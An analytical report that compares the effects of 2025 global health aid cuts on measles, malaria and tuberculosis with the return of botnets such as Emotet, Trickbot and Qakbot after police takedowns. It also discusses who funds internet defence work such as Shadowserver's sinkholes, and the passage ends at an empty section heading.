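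Fifty-nine countries had large or disruptive measles outbreaks in 2025, yet an estimated 72,000 people died of the disease worldwide, the lowest number on record. Both can be true because the number of countries with outbreaks does not measure how many people fell ill or how well hospitals treated them. About 73,000 people caught measles in the Americas that year, less than 1 per cent of nearly 10 million worldwide, so the outbreaks that ended North American countries' elimination status hardly affect the global total.

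Malaria control has not recovered. *World Malaria Report 2025*, WHO's annual assessment, estimates that there were 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before. Population growth explains part of the long-term increase, but not a rise of more than 3 per cent in one year. Temporary clinic closures in 2020 are also unlikely to explain a rise four years later. In allAfrica (2026), a WHO official in Kenya blames climate change, resistance, falling donor support and the limited reach of control measures. Funding was already short before the 2025 aid cuts. UN News (2025) reports that global malaria funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion, 42 per cent of the target.

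The 2025 aid cuts cannot have caused the rise in malaria deaths in 2024. Some coverage blurs the order of events, including Galvin's (2025) headline, *Malaria deaths rose last year as funding cuts risk resurgence, WHO warns*. United to Beat Malaria (2025), a campaign group, makes it clearer that the WHO report's data predate the cuts.

### What donors ended and what they restored

In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid, and over the following months it dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of the country's health work abroad. The administration ended 79 per cent of USAID's tuberculosis awards, according to an analysis by the research organization KFF cited in CIDRAP's *WHO: Funding cuts threaten global progress against TB*. Those awards had paid for health workers, patient support, screening and the search for new cases.

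The complete halt was temporary. The government restored some of the aid, and waivers allowed certain life-saving treatment to resume. Kenya's health ministry says in Radio Generation's *Donor retreat puts Kenya's HIV, TB and malaria gains under pressure* that the halt still left gaps in the country's HIV and tuberculosis services. Other donors also made cuts. Britain, for example, announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The Global Fund, which depends on such donors, cut $1.4 billion from programmes it was already supporting.

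Domestic funding for tuberculosis rose by more than international donor funding fell in 2025. Donor funding fell from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $0.94 billion in 2025, while domestic funding rose from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) says the domestic increase "partly" offset the donors' decline. Both changes were about 14 per cent, but in dollars the increase was more than four times the decline. But only 13 of the 23 countries most exposed to the cuts increased their tuberculosis funding.

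### Modelled deaths and recorded deaths

Widely quoted death tolls from the aid cuts come from models. *A deadly equation* (Pretorius, 2025) estimated the effect of losing US tuberculosis funding in 26 heavily affected countries between 2025 and 2030. It modelled representative countries, grouped by their dependence on US funds, and extrapolated to the rest.

| How services recover | Extra cases, 2025–2030 | Extra deaths, 2025–2030 |
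|---|---|---|
| Within three months | 0.63 million | 99,900 |
| Within one year | 1.66 million | 268,600 |
| Long-term reduction | 10.67 million | 2,243,700 |

WHO's estimates for the first year show no such increase. Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025, 4 per cent fewer than in 2024, and Katherine Floyd, who leads WHO's monitoring of the disease, saw "no clear-cut negative impact" on services in the data reported so far. The two milder scenarios are still compatible with these figures. Spread evenly over six years, 99,900 deaths come to about 17,000 a year, or 1.5 per cent of the global total, too few to stand out. The worst case averages 374,000 a year and would eventually be obvious, but most of those deaths should come late, after untreated patients have infected others. The figures so far are therefore evidence against an immediate collapse, but they give little indication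 of what will happen by 2030.

Counts of services delivered are available sooner than counts of deaths. In 2025, programmes supported by the Global Fund treated 7.4 million people for tuberculosis, about as many as the year before, and gave HIV drugs to 1.3 million more people. They distributed 196 million bed nets, up from 162 million. TimesLIVE's *Aid cuts threaten disease prevention progress, warns Global Fund chief* (2026) reports that prevention fared worse. The number of people taking preventive HIV drugs fell by 300,000 to 1.1 million, the search for new tuberculosis cases was disrupted, and some malaria campaigns started late.

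Protecting treatment first was the right choice for the patients alive in 2025, but it delayed the visible harm. A patient who loses HIV drugs soon becomes ill, while a person who loses preventive drugs may catch the virus a year later and get a diagnosis years after that. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, wrote in its *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) that the picture was "less alarming than we anticipated". He told reporters that he did not want people to conclude the world could manage with less money. He has an interest in that message because his organization depends on donations, but the cuts to prevention are real.

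### Malaria in southern Africa and Burkina Faso

The Citizen's *Malaria deaths set to rise as global aid cuts deepen crisis* reported warnings of more than 100,000 additional malaria deaths in 2025. Sands predicted that the year's figures "will most likely show even more cases and deaths" (*Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*). In October 2026 the WHO official in Kenya was still quoting estimates for 2024, so nobody could yet check either forecast against a global total.

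In allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), Jaishree Raman writes that malaria cases in the region have risen over the past two years and that several countries have reported reversals. Zimbabwe had more than twice as many cases in the first four months of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, and many reports attributed the rise to the loss of American funding.

Rain explains at least part of Zimbabwe's rise in malaria. An El Niño drought in early 2024 had left mosquitoes with few places to breed, so cases that year were unusually low, and heavier rain followed. The American aid freeze in late January 2025 probably came too late to disrupt most of that season's spraying, which is normally done before the rains, but it could still have interrupted supplies of tests, nets and medicines during the peak months. Later seasons are a better test of the cuts' effects because programmes had to prepare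 for them without the lost money, although flooding complicates those seasons too. Comparing districts with similar rainfall but different losses of American support would help to separate the effects of rain from those of the cuts.

Malaria did not rise everywhere when aid fell. In Burkina Faso, reported cases fell by 32 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and deaths fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The article, by a charity that works there, says that deaths among young children fell by almost 60 per cent, but its own figures show a fall from 2,200 to 1,300, or about 41 per cent.

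Better tools may have offset some of the harm. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that newer nets with two active ingredients made up 84 per cent of all new nets distributed, and that 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines. Sands says in Avvenire's *Aids, Tbc e malaria* (2026) that where mosquitoes resist insecticide, the newer nets reduce cases by up to 45 per cent compared with standard ones. A programme with less money could therefore protect as many people as before, at least until the nets wear out.

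### A short interruption and a lasting loss

When the lockdowns ended, most nurses, laboratories and supply contracts were still there, so tuberculosis programmes could resume their work and look for the patients they had missed. Some countries even had better laboratories and disease monitoring than before, because donors had paid for them during the pandemic. Those gains are now fading, according to the Global Fund's performance report, and the special COVID-19 money began to run out in 2025.

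A cancelled award does more lasting damage. Outreach workers lose their jobs and find others, and the people who knew which villages had run out of medicine leave too. In UA.News' *International respiratory societies warn of risks to HIV and TB programs*, Mohendrane Archary of the University of KwaZulu-Natal says American cuts weakened data collection, medicine forecasting, training and case detection in South Africa. The health department took over some of this work, but the abrupt end of services left a significant gap.

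In Pretorius's model, the number of extra deaths depends heavily on how long the loss lasts. Extending recovery from three months to a year raises them less than threefold, while a long-term reduction raises them another eightfold. The pandemic also had the accidental benefit of keeping infectious people at home, which the aid cuts lack. But the pandemic hit every government at once, whereas in 2025 many could move money from elsewhere in their budgets. If they can keep doing so, the cuts may resemble a short interruption, though one year of higher domestic spending is too little evidence to judge by.

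### When the cuts fall on surveillance

Health services record only the infections they find. If infections rise by a quarter while the share that clinics detect falls from 80 to 64 per cent, the number of recorded cases stays the same. A cut to testing can therefore contribute to a rise in infections and also hide it. Friends of the Global Fight, which lobbies for the Global Fund in the United States, says that the 2025 cuts disrupted malaria surveillance as well as the distribution of mosquito nets.

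WHO's global estimates only partly correct for this. Its figures imply that health services diagnosed 79 per cent of people who developed tuberculosis in 2025, a share stable since 2023, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Nobody can count undiagnosed patients, so WHO infers their number from surveys, death records and models. If a country stops its surveys, the estimate relies more on the earlier trend, and may not show a new rise until somebody pays for another survey. The United States had also been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask households in poorer countries about child deaths, vaccination and bed nets. It ended that support in 2025, and private donors later paid to continue only some of the surveys.

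Proving harm takes even longer because it requires reliable data from before and after the cut. WHO usually publishes its malaria estimates in December of the following year, so the effects of a freeze in January 2025 would first appear in a global total almost two years later. Governments must set at least one more annual budget before then, without a measured rise in deaths to justify restoring the money.

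## Botnets that came back: Emotet, Trickbot and Qakbot

Researchers who track botnets can spot a return on the day it begins, whereas health officials may wait almost two years for a figure that shows whether a budget cut did harm. On 14 November 2021, security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that computers infected with the malicious program Trickbot were downloading a new version of another, Emotet. Authorities from eight countries had taken over Emotet's servers almost ten months earlier, and police had since deleted the program from victims' machines. Trickbot had survived attacks by Microsoft and the US military in autumn 2020.

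### How a botnet works and what a takedown can remove

Emotet usually arrived by email, in a Word document. If the recipient opened the document and enabled its macros, which are small programs stored inside it, the macros downloaded Emotet. The infected computer then contacted a control server for instructions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that infected test machines began sending spam within 35 to 45 minutes. A single machine could send a dozen or more emails a minute, often disguised as replies to real messages stolen from the victim. Emotet's reproduction number therefore depended on how many recipients opened the document and enabled macros.

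Emotet's operators made money by selling access to the computers it had infected. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a company's files and demand payment, could pay to have their software installed on those computers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names Trickbot and the ransomware Ryuk among the operations that benefited. One computer could therefore carry software from several gangs, and each gang had a commercial reason to help the others recover.

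Defenders can disrupt this business by seizing servers or getting a court to make hosting companies switch them off. They can take over the domain names that infected machines contact for instructions and redirect the traffic to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run. They sometimes keep sinkholes running for many years, as with the Conficker worm. They can also delete the malware from infected machines, arrest the criminals and confiscate their money. Criminals recover from some of these losses much faster than others. They can rent a new server in a day, but infecting tens of thousands of new machines takes weeks, and a gang whose programmers are in prison may never replace them.

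| Botnet | Servers | Malware on victims' machines | Operators | First signs of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickbot, autumn 2020 | 120 of 128 disabled | Mostly left in place | Leaders free | Within days |
| Emotet, January and April 2021 | Several hundred seized | Deleted, but other gangs' software stayed | Two suspects identified, others free | After almost ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Seized | Deleted | No arrests announced | After less than four months, on a small scale |

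Emotet and Qakbot, which lost their infected machines, stayed inactive much longer than Trickbot. Three cases are too few to prove that cleaning the machines caused the longer gaps, especially since operators sometimes take long breaks by choice.

### Trickbot was rebuilt during the campaign against it

On 22 September 2020 somebody with access to Trickbot's control system sent the infected computers a false control server address. The address was each computer's own, so it contacted itself and received nothing. Intel 471 (2020), a company that monitors criminal networks, saw the control servers send out correct addresses later that day, but judged that the gang had probably lost several thousand machines. A second attack followed on 1 October. The Washington Post attributed the operation to US Cyber Command, part of the Defense Department, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). Officials told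 the newspaper that they expected only to distract Trickbot's operators "for at least a while", not to dismantle the botnet for good.

The attack was cleverer than its modest aim suggests. Trickbot's designers had prepared for losing every server by giving the malware a fallback address in a decentralized naming system that no single company controls. But infected computers accepted new settings only if they had a higher version number than the last ones, and Cyber Command had given its settings the highest number possible, so the computers would reject any that Trickbot sent later. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) quotes chat logs that a Ukrainian researcher leaked from Conti, a ransomware gang with much the same leaders as Trickbot. In the logs, one leader admitted to colleagues that he did not know how to get the machines back.

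So the gang spent several weeks infecting new computers, and by late October its network reached into 428 American medical facilities. A manager proposed attacking them all at once to cause panic. On 28 October the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned hospitals of an imminent threat. At least a dozen health organizations suffered ransomware attacks that week, apparently not many more than usual.

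Microsoft had meanwhile obtained a court order and begun its own operation against Trickbot on 12 October. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified. When the operators tried to add 59 more, Microsoft had 58 of them disabled. Microsoft could find a new server, trace its host and have the server shut down in under three hours. It concluded that the operators were now busier replacing servers than starting new attacks.

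Altogether, Microsoft counted 120 of 128 servers disabled, or 94 per cent, but that share is a poor guide to how many infected machines had lost contact. If each machine held a random list of 20 of the 128 addresses (an invented figure), about three in four would still have had the address of at least one of the eight working servers. Defenders also disagreed about how many servers the botnet had. Intel 471 had seen the operators list 579 server addresses since August, but could confirm only 60 as working.

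The gang also kept the data it had stolen, which seizing servers could not recover. Alex Holden, who runs the security company Hold Security, told KrebsOnSecurity that the gang had passwords and financial data from more than 2.7 million computers, and that its ransomware business was almost back to normal by 10 October.

Researchers at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 Trickbot victims in 149 countries from November 2020 onwards (Ladutska, Trafimchuk et al., 2021). That total accumulated over about a year, so the botnet was smaller at any one time. Trickbot was the most prevalent malware they tracked in May, June and September 2021.

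Trickbot's operators shut it down themselves on 24 February 2022, but most of them stayed in business. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) attributes the shutdown to better detection of the ageing malware, which made access to infected machines harder to obtain and sell, and to Conti's hiring of several of the gang's senior members. They went on developing a replacement called BazarBackdoor. CyberScoop's *TrickBot malware suddenly got quiet, researchers say* adds that the operators had probably also moved to Emotet.

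### Emotet came back through a partner

In January 2021 police went further against Emotet, replacing the malware on its servers with a file of their own, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Infected computers downloaded the file at their next scheduled update, and it cut them off from the criminals. Investigators had identified the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. On 25 April police used the same update channel to uninstall Emotet, according to the US health department's briefing *Emotet the Enduring and Persistent Threat to the HPH*.

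The police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. This was a large gap, because Emotet had spent years installing Trickbot, and Trickbot had installed Emotet in return. When Emotet's operators wanted to start again, they had no infected machines from which to send spam, and Trickbot supplied some. Cisco Talos, a security research group, saw several Trickbot control servers ordering infected computers to fetch and run the new Emotet. It is unclear how many of those computers were old Emotet victims, since Trickbot had infected many others by then.

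Stolen data helped here as well. Many of the first new emails that Cisco Talos examined posed as replies to conversations from around October 2020, three months before the takedown. Demand for Emotet's services had also survived. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the security company AdvIntel, which believed that Conti's operators had done much to bring Emotet back because they relied on it to get into companies' networks.

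How far did it recover? The available counts measure different things.

| Measure | Before the takedown | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers identified | 1.6 million (April 2020 to January 2021) | 130,000 (November 2021 to early March 2022) |
| Control servers identified | More than 300 (in May 2019) | About 200 (in nearly four months) |
| Volume of activity | Level of January 2021 | At least half that level (late 2021) |

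*Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, is the source for the counts of computers and servers after the return, and the estimate of activity comes from Ladutska and colleagues. The total of infected computers after the return is only 8 per cent of the total before the takedown, but it covers a much shorter period. An average of about 5,500 machines a day were newly identified before the takedown and 1,200 a day after the return, so by this rough measure Emotet had regained about a fifth of its former pace.

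Unit 42 estimates that a few hundred infected computers can send hundreds of thousands of emails a day, so spam can recover long before the botnet does. This helps explain how Emotet regained half its former activity with far fewer machines. The number of machines hardly grew until mid-January 2022 and then rose quickly. Kaspersky (2022), another security company, found that Emotet's activity tripled in one month early that year. The growth was not steady, however, and shortly after 4 March Black Lotus Labs counted only 2,855 infected machines, compared with an average of 40,000 a day in 2019.

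A change to Microsoft Office may have done Emotet more lasting damage than the police did. In late July 2022 Microsoft finished rolling out an update that blocked macros in documents from the internet, and Emotet infections fell sharply. The operators resumed in November after a four-month break. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* (2022) shows that they could still send spam in enormous volumes, but infecting people was harder. In March 2023 they tried different tricks in three smaller campaigns, but two of the campaigns still relied on the blocked macros. The security company ESET reported on its research site that it had seen no activity from either of Emotet's two networks since early April 2023 (WeLiveSecurity, 2023).

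In disease terms, the takedowns removed infected machines, while the macro block lowered Emotet's R0 because the same spam led to fewer infections. The block keeps working without continued policing, much as better housing can keep reducing malaria after insecticide spraying stops. But it is not certain that the block explains Emotet's decline. Emotet's operators had stopped for more than five months in 2020 without any takedown, and ESET also considered a holiday or a change of owner as explanations. Qakbot had relied on the same kind of documents, and its operators found other ways to infect machines.

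### Qakbot's machines were cleaned, but its operators moved on

By August 2023 Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation in seven countries that took down its servers, deleted the malware from victims' computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. To delete the malware, the FBI redirected infected computers to its own servers, which sent them an uninstaller. The operation combined most of what earlier ones had done separately, but no arrests were announced.

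In mid-December 2023 Microsoft reported a small new Qakbot campaign that targeted the hospitality industry with emails disguised as messages from the US tax authority. Researchers described other small campaigns over the following months, and some of the new versions of the malware looked like tests. The Qakbot takedown worked far better than the one against Trickbot, judged by the number of infected machines.

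In May 2025 US prosecutors charged a Russian, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the Qakbot operation. According to the indictment, he and his associates turned to other methods after the takedown, such as flooding a company's staff with junk email and then posing as technicians who could fix it, and kept helping ransomware gangs into 2025. He has not been tried, but if the charges are accurate, counting Qakbot infections would not have detected most of what its operators did after the takedown.

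### Did defenders look away?

Botnets are often said to return because police and companies celebrate a takedown and then turn to the next problem. The best evidence for this comes from Trickbot. Microsoft tied its effort to the US presidential election of 3 November 2020 and promised further court orders "between now and election day". In The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon Tried to Take Down These Hackers. They’re Back* (2021), Amy Hogan-Burney, who led Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, called the operation "absolutely a success" because its main goal had been to protect the election. With that goal, everyone involved could treat the work as finished once the election was over.

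She also said that her team now regarded Trickbot as a continuing task. It had worked with internet providers in Brazil and elsewhere in Latin America to replace infected routers door to door, and had disabled servers as far away as Afghanistan. US prosecutors charged two of the gang's programmers in 2021. In *Trickbot rising* (2021), IBM judged that the gang had recovered from both the 2020 attacks and one of the arrests.

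The dates are stronger evidence against the idea that attention lapsed. Trickbot's operators repaired their control system within a day of the first attack and had infected tens of thousands of new machines by late October, when the US military, Microsoft and several security companies were all working against them. Intel 471 had predicted on 12 October, without assuming that anyone would lose interest, that the effect would be short because Trickbot had backup channels, new machines were easy to infect and the operators were free.

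Emotet's return does not fit the account well either, because it was more the result of an unfinished job than of a lapse. Cryptolaemus, a volunteer group that had helped police with the takedown, was still watching ten months later. In The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), the group said of the route through Trickbot, "we knew it could be a way to come back". The defenders could not close that route because Trickbot was still running.

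The operators were these botnets' reservoir, and police could not reach most of them. After the Emotet takedown, Ukrainian police identified two participants and raided a residence, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Most of the leaders of Trickbot and Conti were in Russia, and more attention from American and European authorities would not have brought them within reach. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that leaked chats showed Conti was protected from prosecution there as long as it left Russian organizations alone. When Russian investigators reopened a case in October 2021 after an American request, a gang member told the others that he had been assured it would be closed within weeks.

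A drop in defenders' effort could still have made the returns larger. Ladutska and colleagues remark that taking down a botnet is easier than keeping it down, and Trickbot gained its 140,000 victims after the most intense period of the campaign against it. To test this, researchers would need monthly records of servers disabled, court orders and staff time, alongside the number of infected machines. Nobody has published such records for Trickbot, Emotet or Qakbot. For now, the operators who remained free and the partners that survived explain why these botnets returned, and a drop in effort is at most a plausible reason why Trickbot grew so large again.

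### What takedowns achieve when someone measures them

The best measurements come from a related criminal trade, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for hire. For a few tens of dollars a month, a service known as a "booter" will flood a chosen website with so much traffic that it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks worldwide and check whether they become rarer after police act. With Emotet or Qakbot, they usually have only the number of infections with that particular malware, which leaves out criminals who switch to something else.

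*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, estimated how far each police action moved weekly attack counts from their expected course. The estimates came from a statistical model fitted to five years of attack records from decoy computers and to the totals that booters advertise on their own sites. Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter led to a significant but brief fall in attacks. Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. When a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of several sites cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

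*Assessing the Aftermath*, a 2025 paper by Vu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, examined a larger campaign. Police in several countries seized dozens of booter sites in December 2022 and another group in May 2023. The study combined attack records from universities and companies with web traffic, visits to the seized addresses and users' conversations.

| Result | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
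|---|---|---|
| Seized sites that returned | More than half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20 to 40 per cent fewer | Little or none |

Sites that returned under a new address lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, presumably because customers could not find them or no longer trusted them. Even so, attacks stayed down for six weeks at most, so some customers must have found other suppliers.

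The second takedown achieved less than the first. Most of the 13 addresses that the United States seized in May belonged to services it had already targeted in December, so the owners had recent practice in recovering. The two waves were about 21 weeks apart. If each suppressed attacks for six weeks, the market could operate normally for the other 15. But Vu and colleagues found signs of a cumulative effect that the attack counts did not capture. Users talked more about the risk of getting caught, and some operators left the business.

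These results probably apply only partly to botnets. A booter depends on casual customers who find it through a web search, while Emotet sold access to a few professional gangs that knew how to contact it. On the other hand, a booter can reopen as soon as it has a new address, whereas a botnet that has lost its infected machines must first infect new ones.

### Operation Endgame, Danabot and Lumma

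Since 2024, European and American police have tried to put this kind of repeated pressure on malware. In Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, they attack several services at once, publish the names of suspects and return some months later. Europol announced these figures for three large rounds.

| Round | Servers taken down | Arrests and warrants | Targets included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | Four arrests | Trickbot, IcedID, Bumblebee |
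| May 2025 | About 300 | Warrants for 20 people | Danabot, Qakbot, Trickbot, Bumblebee |
| November 2025 | More than 1,000 | One arrest | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT |

The targets are mostly programs that steal passwords or give other criminals their first access to a computer. Police targeted some of them twice. Bumblebee was circulating again by October 2024, five months after the first round, and police included it in the next. A longer list of seized servers can mean that the operation was better, but it can also mean that there was more to seize.

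Danabot, which steals banking details and installs other malware, had infected more than 300,000 computers by the May 2025 round, when US prosecutors charged 16 people. Most of the accused were out of reach, as Trickbot's leaders had been. In November 2025 the security company Zscaler found a new version in use, with new control servers. Danabot's six-month absence was longer than Trickbot's but shorter than Emotet's.

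Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals, came back faster. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domain names in the same month, May 2025. Microsoft had found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the preceding two months. By July attacks were close to their earlier level. They fell again in the autumn, after unknown people, possibly competitors, published personal details of Lumma's alleged staff, and many customers switched to a rival program. The security company Bitdefender reported that Lumma was spreading widely again by early 2026. If the leak caused the autumn decline, its effect lasted longer than that of the domain seizures, but still only a matter of months.

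Operation Endgame's rounds came 12 months and then six months apart, and Danabot and Lumma each recovered within six months. Strikes that far apart look more like separate takedowns than sustained suppression. Microsoft came closer to continuous pressure against Trickbot in October 2020, when it removed new servers within hours and kept the operators busy. But that effort targeted only one botnet, and the same gang still broke into hundreds of medical facilities that month.

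Repeated takedowns could have a slower effect. Each round gives police more names, seized databases and wallets, and a suspect who cannot be arrested at home may one day travel. Customers may also decide that a service the police have entered twice is not worth paying for, as some booter users did. Testing whether Endgame has this effect would require counting all ransomware attacks and password thefts, as Vu and colleagues did for booter attacks, rather than only those involving the programs on Endgame's list. That count would be much harder because ransomware victims often keep quiet.

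## Who pays for the defence of the internet

After a botnet takedown, computers that are still infected can keep trying to contact their old controllers for years. Meanwhile, somebody has to keep criminals from taking over the controllers' addresses and warn the computers' owners. Much of this work is done by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that provides its services for free and costs at least $5 million a year to run, according to Shadowserver (2025). In 2020 it lost its main sponsor and had ten weeks to move its data centre.

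Other organizations publish lists of internet addresses that send spam or attacks, so that mail servers and firewalls can block them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw a number, so that a company reading a warning can tell which flaw it has to fix.

### From an infected machine to a letter

Some malware uses an algorithm to generate a new list of domain names, often every day. The criminals run the same algorithm, register one name on the list and wait for infected machines to contact it. Defenders who have worked out the algorithm can generate the list too, months in advance. The table follows one infected home computer in Germany.

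| Step | Who does it | Money needed | Legal order needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which names the malware will try | Researchers | Skilled staff | No |
| Block or seize the names | Police, prosecutors and domain registries | Staff time | Often |
| Send the machine's traffic to a sinkhole and record it | Sinkhole operator | Servers, bandwidth, domain renewals | Usually covered by the seizure order |
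| Report the machine's address to the national cyber agency | Sinkhole operator | Staff and computing | No |
| Pass the address to the internet provider | BSI, the German cyber agency | Public budget | No |
| Find the customer and write to them | Internet provider | Staff time | No |
| Remove the malware | The computer's owner | Perhaps a technician | No |

BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* describes the last steps. A sinkhole records an internet address and a time, but not a name. German providers typically give each customer a new address every 24 hours, so a provider needs both the address and the time to find the right household.

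A failure early in this process does much more damage than one near the end. If nobody blocks the domain name, the criminals can regain control of every computer that is still infected, whereas if a letter never arrives, one computer stays infected but the criminals still can't reach it.

### Conficker's long decline

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but in January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the fix. Infected computers tried to contact 250 new domain names a day. Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group, which set out to register or block each day's domains.

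The group mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the criminals reach part of the botnet. They installed a version that tried 50,000 names a day and could also get updates from other infected machines. In April they used it to push a fake antivirus program, which almost a million people bought for $50 to $100 each.

The criminals later abandoned the botnet, so its decline shows how fast people clean up infected machines when the criminals aren't working against them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed sinkhole records from 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. One machine can appear under many IP addresses in a week, so they measured infection levels by the average number of different addresses per hour, divided by the country's broadband subscribers. They fitted a curve to each country's figures and found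 that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, then fell at a roughly constant percentage rate.

In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year. The slowest declines were about 23 per cent a year and the fastest more than 50 per cent. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, the number of infected machines takes about 18 months to halve and almost ten years to fall to one-hundredth of its peak. If a sinkhole were funded for three years, a quarter of the machines would still be infected when it closed.

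Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, set up national centres to pass infection data to internet providers and help customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries. The difference between countries with and without centres could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.54). But there were so few centres that the test could have missed a modest effect. German staff also said much of their country's response came before its centre opened in 2010.

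Technological development and the use of unlicensed software together explained 78 per cent of the variation in how badly countries were infected at the peak. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would fix the flaw and remove the worm.

Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues consider that a mistake, since a machine with one old infection is probably open to others. About 15 per cent of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a more recent and serious threat, also appeared in Conficker's, but the overlap was only 6 per cent when the two were compared day by day. Asghari and colleagues recommend that clean-up programmes support sinkholes for the long term, and perhaps pay for them. Finland, which has had a system for notifying infected users since 2005, kept its infection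 rates consistently low.

Conficker's sinkhole servers also failed at times, once for several weeks, but the number of infected machines was about the same when the servers came back. These gaps in monitoring did little visible harm, whereas missing domain names in March 2009 did lasting damage because the criminals were still trying to get back in.

### Renewing the Avalanche orders

Avalanche registered domain names and ran servers for other criminals, who used them to control about 20 families of malware. Police and prosecutors shut it down on 30 November 2016 but did not delete the malware from victims' machines. BSI's *"Avalanche" botnet infrastructure* warns that the criminals could regain control of those machines. Officials had to keep blocking the domain names that the malware would generate next.

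| Round | Domain names | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 832,000 | First round, with court orders where available and voluntary cooperation elsewhere |
| 2017 | 840,000 | Police added another botnet, Andromeda |
| 2018 | 854,000 | Only US court orders were available |
| 2019 | Almost 2 million | Officials looked five years ahead, to 2024 |

The first three counts come from Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018), which explains that the organizers had hoped to stop after the second round. Then a Russian domain name that nobody had managed to sinkhole became available again. Shadowserver bought it in August 2018, and infected machines at more than two million additional addresses began contacting its sinkhole. That helped persuade police to run a third round. Police could not get German court orders that year, so the US Justice Department and the FBI obtained American ones. If the American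 authorities had also declined, registries would have had to decide for themselves whether to cooperate.

The work also takes care, because the malware sometimes generates a name that belongs to an innocent business. Investigators had to check about 2,500 registered names by hand in 2017 and 1,400 in 2018. In *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020) trained a machine-learning model to sort malicious names from harmless ones, and left the hardest cases to people. This combination was 97.6 per cent accurate on the 2017 and 2018 names, and the model cut manual work in the 2019 round by 77 per cent.

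In January 2020, infected machines at more than two million IP addresses were still trying to contact the Avalanche network. Officials had planned five years of domain blocking at once, which spared them several annual renewals. But any machine still infected in 2025 could generate domain names that weren't on the 2019 list, so officials would have had to act again to block them.

### Shadowserver loses its sponsor

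On 16 March 2020 Shadowserver announced that Cisco, the networking company that had been its main funder for more than 15 years, was withdrawing its support. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that Cisco would not explain why but said it might later support the foundation as part of an industry alliance. Shadowserver lost seven American technical staff and had to move 1,340 servers by 26 May, according to MyBroadband's *The Internet needs your help* (2020). Silicon Valley went into lockdown because of COVID-19 a day after Shadowserver's appeal for help began.

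Shadowserver's *Read First* (2020) put the foundation's urgent need at $2.1 million, including $1.7 million for running costs to the end of the year. Ten weeks into the appeal, the security company Trend Micro committed $600,000, according to IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*. Another security company, Avast, gave $500,000. By 8 September the foundation had met its target, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, and it completed the move to a new data centre.

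If the data centre had closed, owners of infected machines would have stopped getting warnings almost at once. Criminals would have taken longer to benefit, because registries had blocked most of the Avalanche domain names without relying on Shadowserver's servers. But somebody would still have had to renew the seized names and provide sinkholes for later police operations. Outsiders might have noticed little change for months, much as measles can stay rare for years after vaccination falls.

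Shadowserver has since built an alliance of paying partners, but it still relies heavily on a few large donors. The British government agreed to fund its core services until March 2025, and less than 1 per cent of the organizations that receive its free reports contribute anything. Shadowserver was still operating in November 2026, when it sent victims' data to network owners after another round of Operation Endgame.

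### The CVE contract

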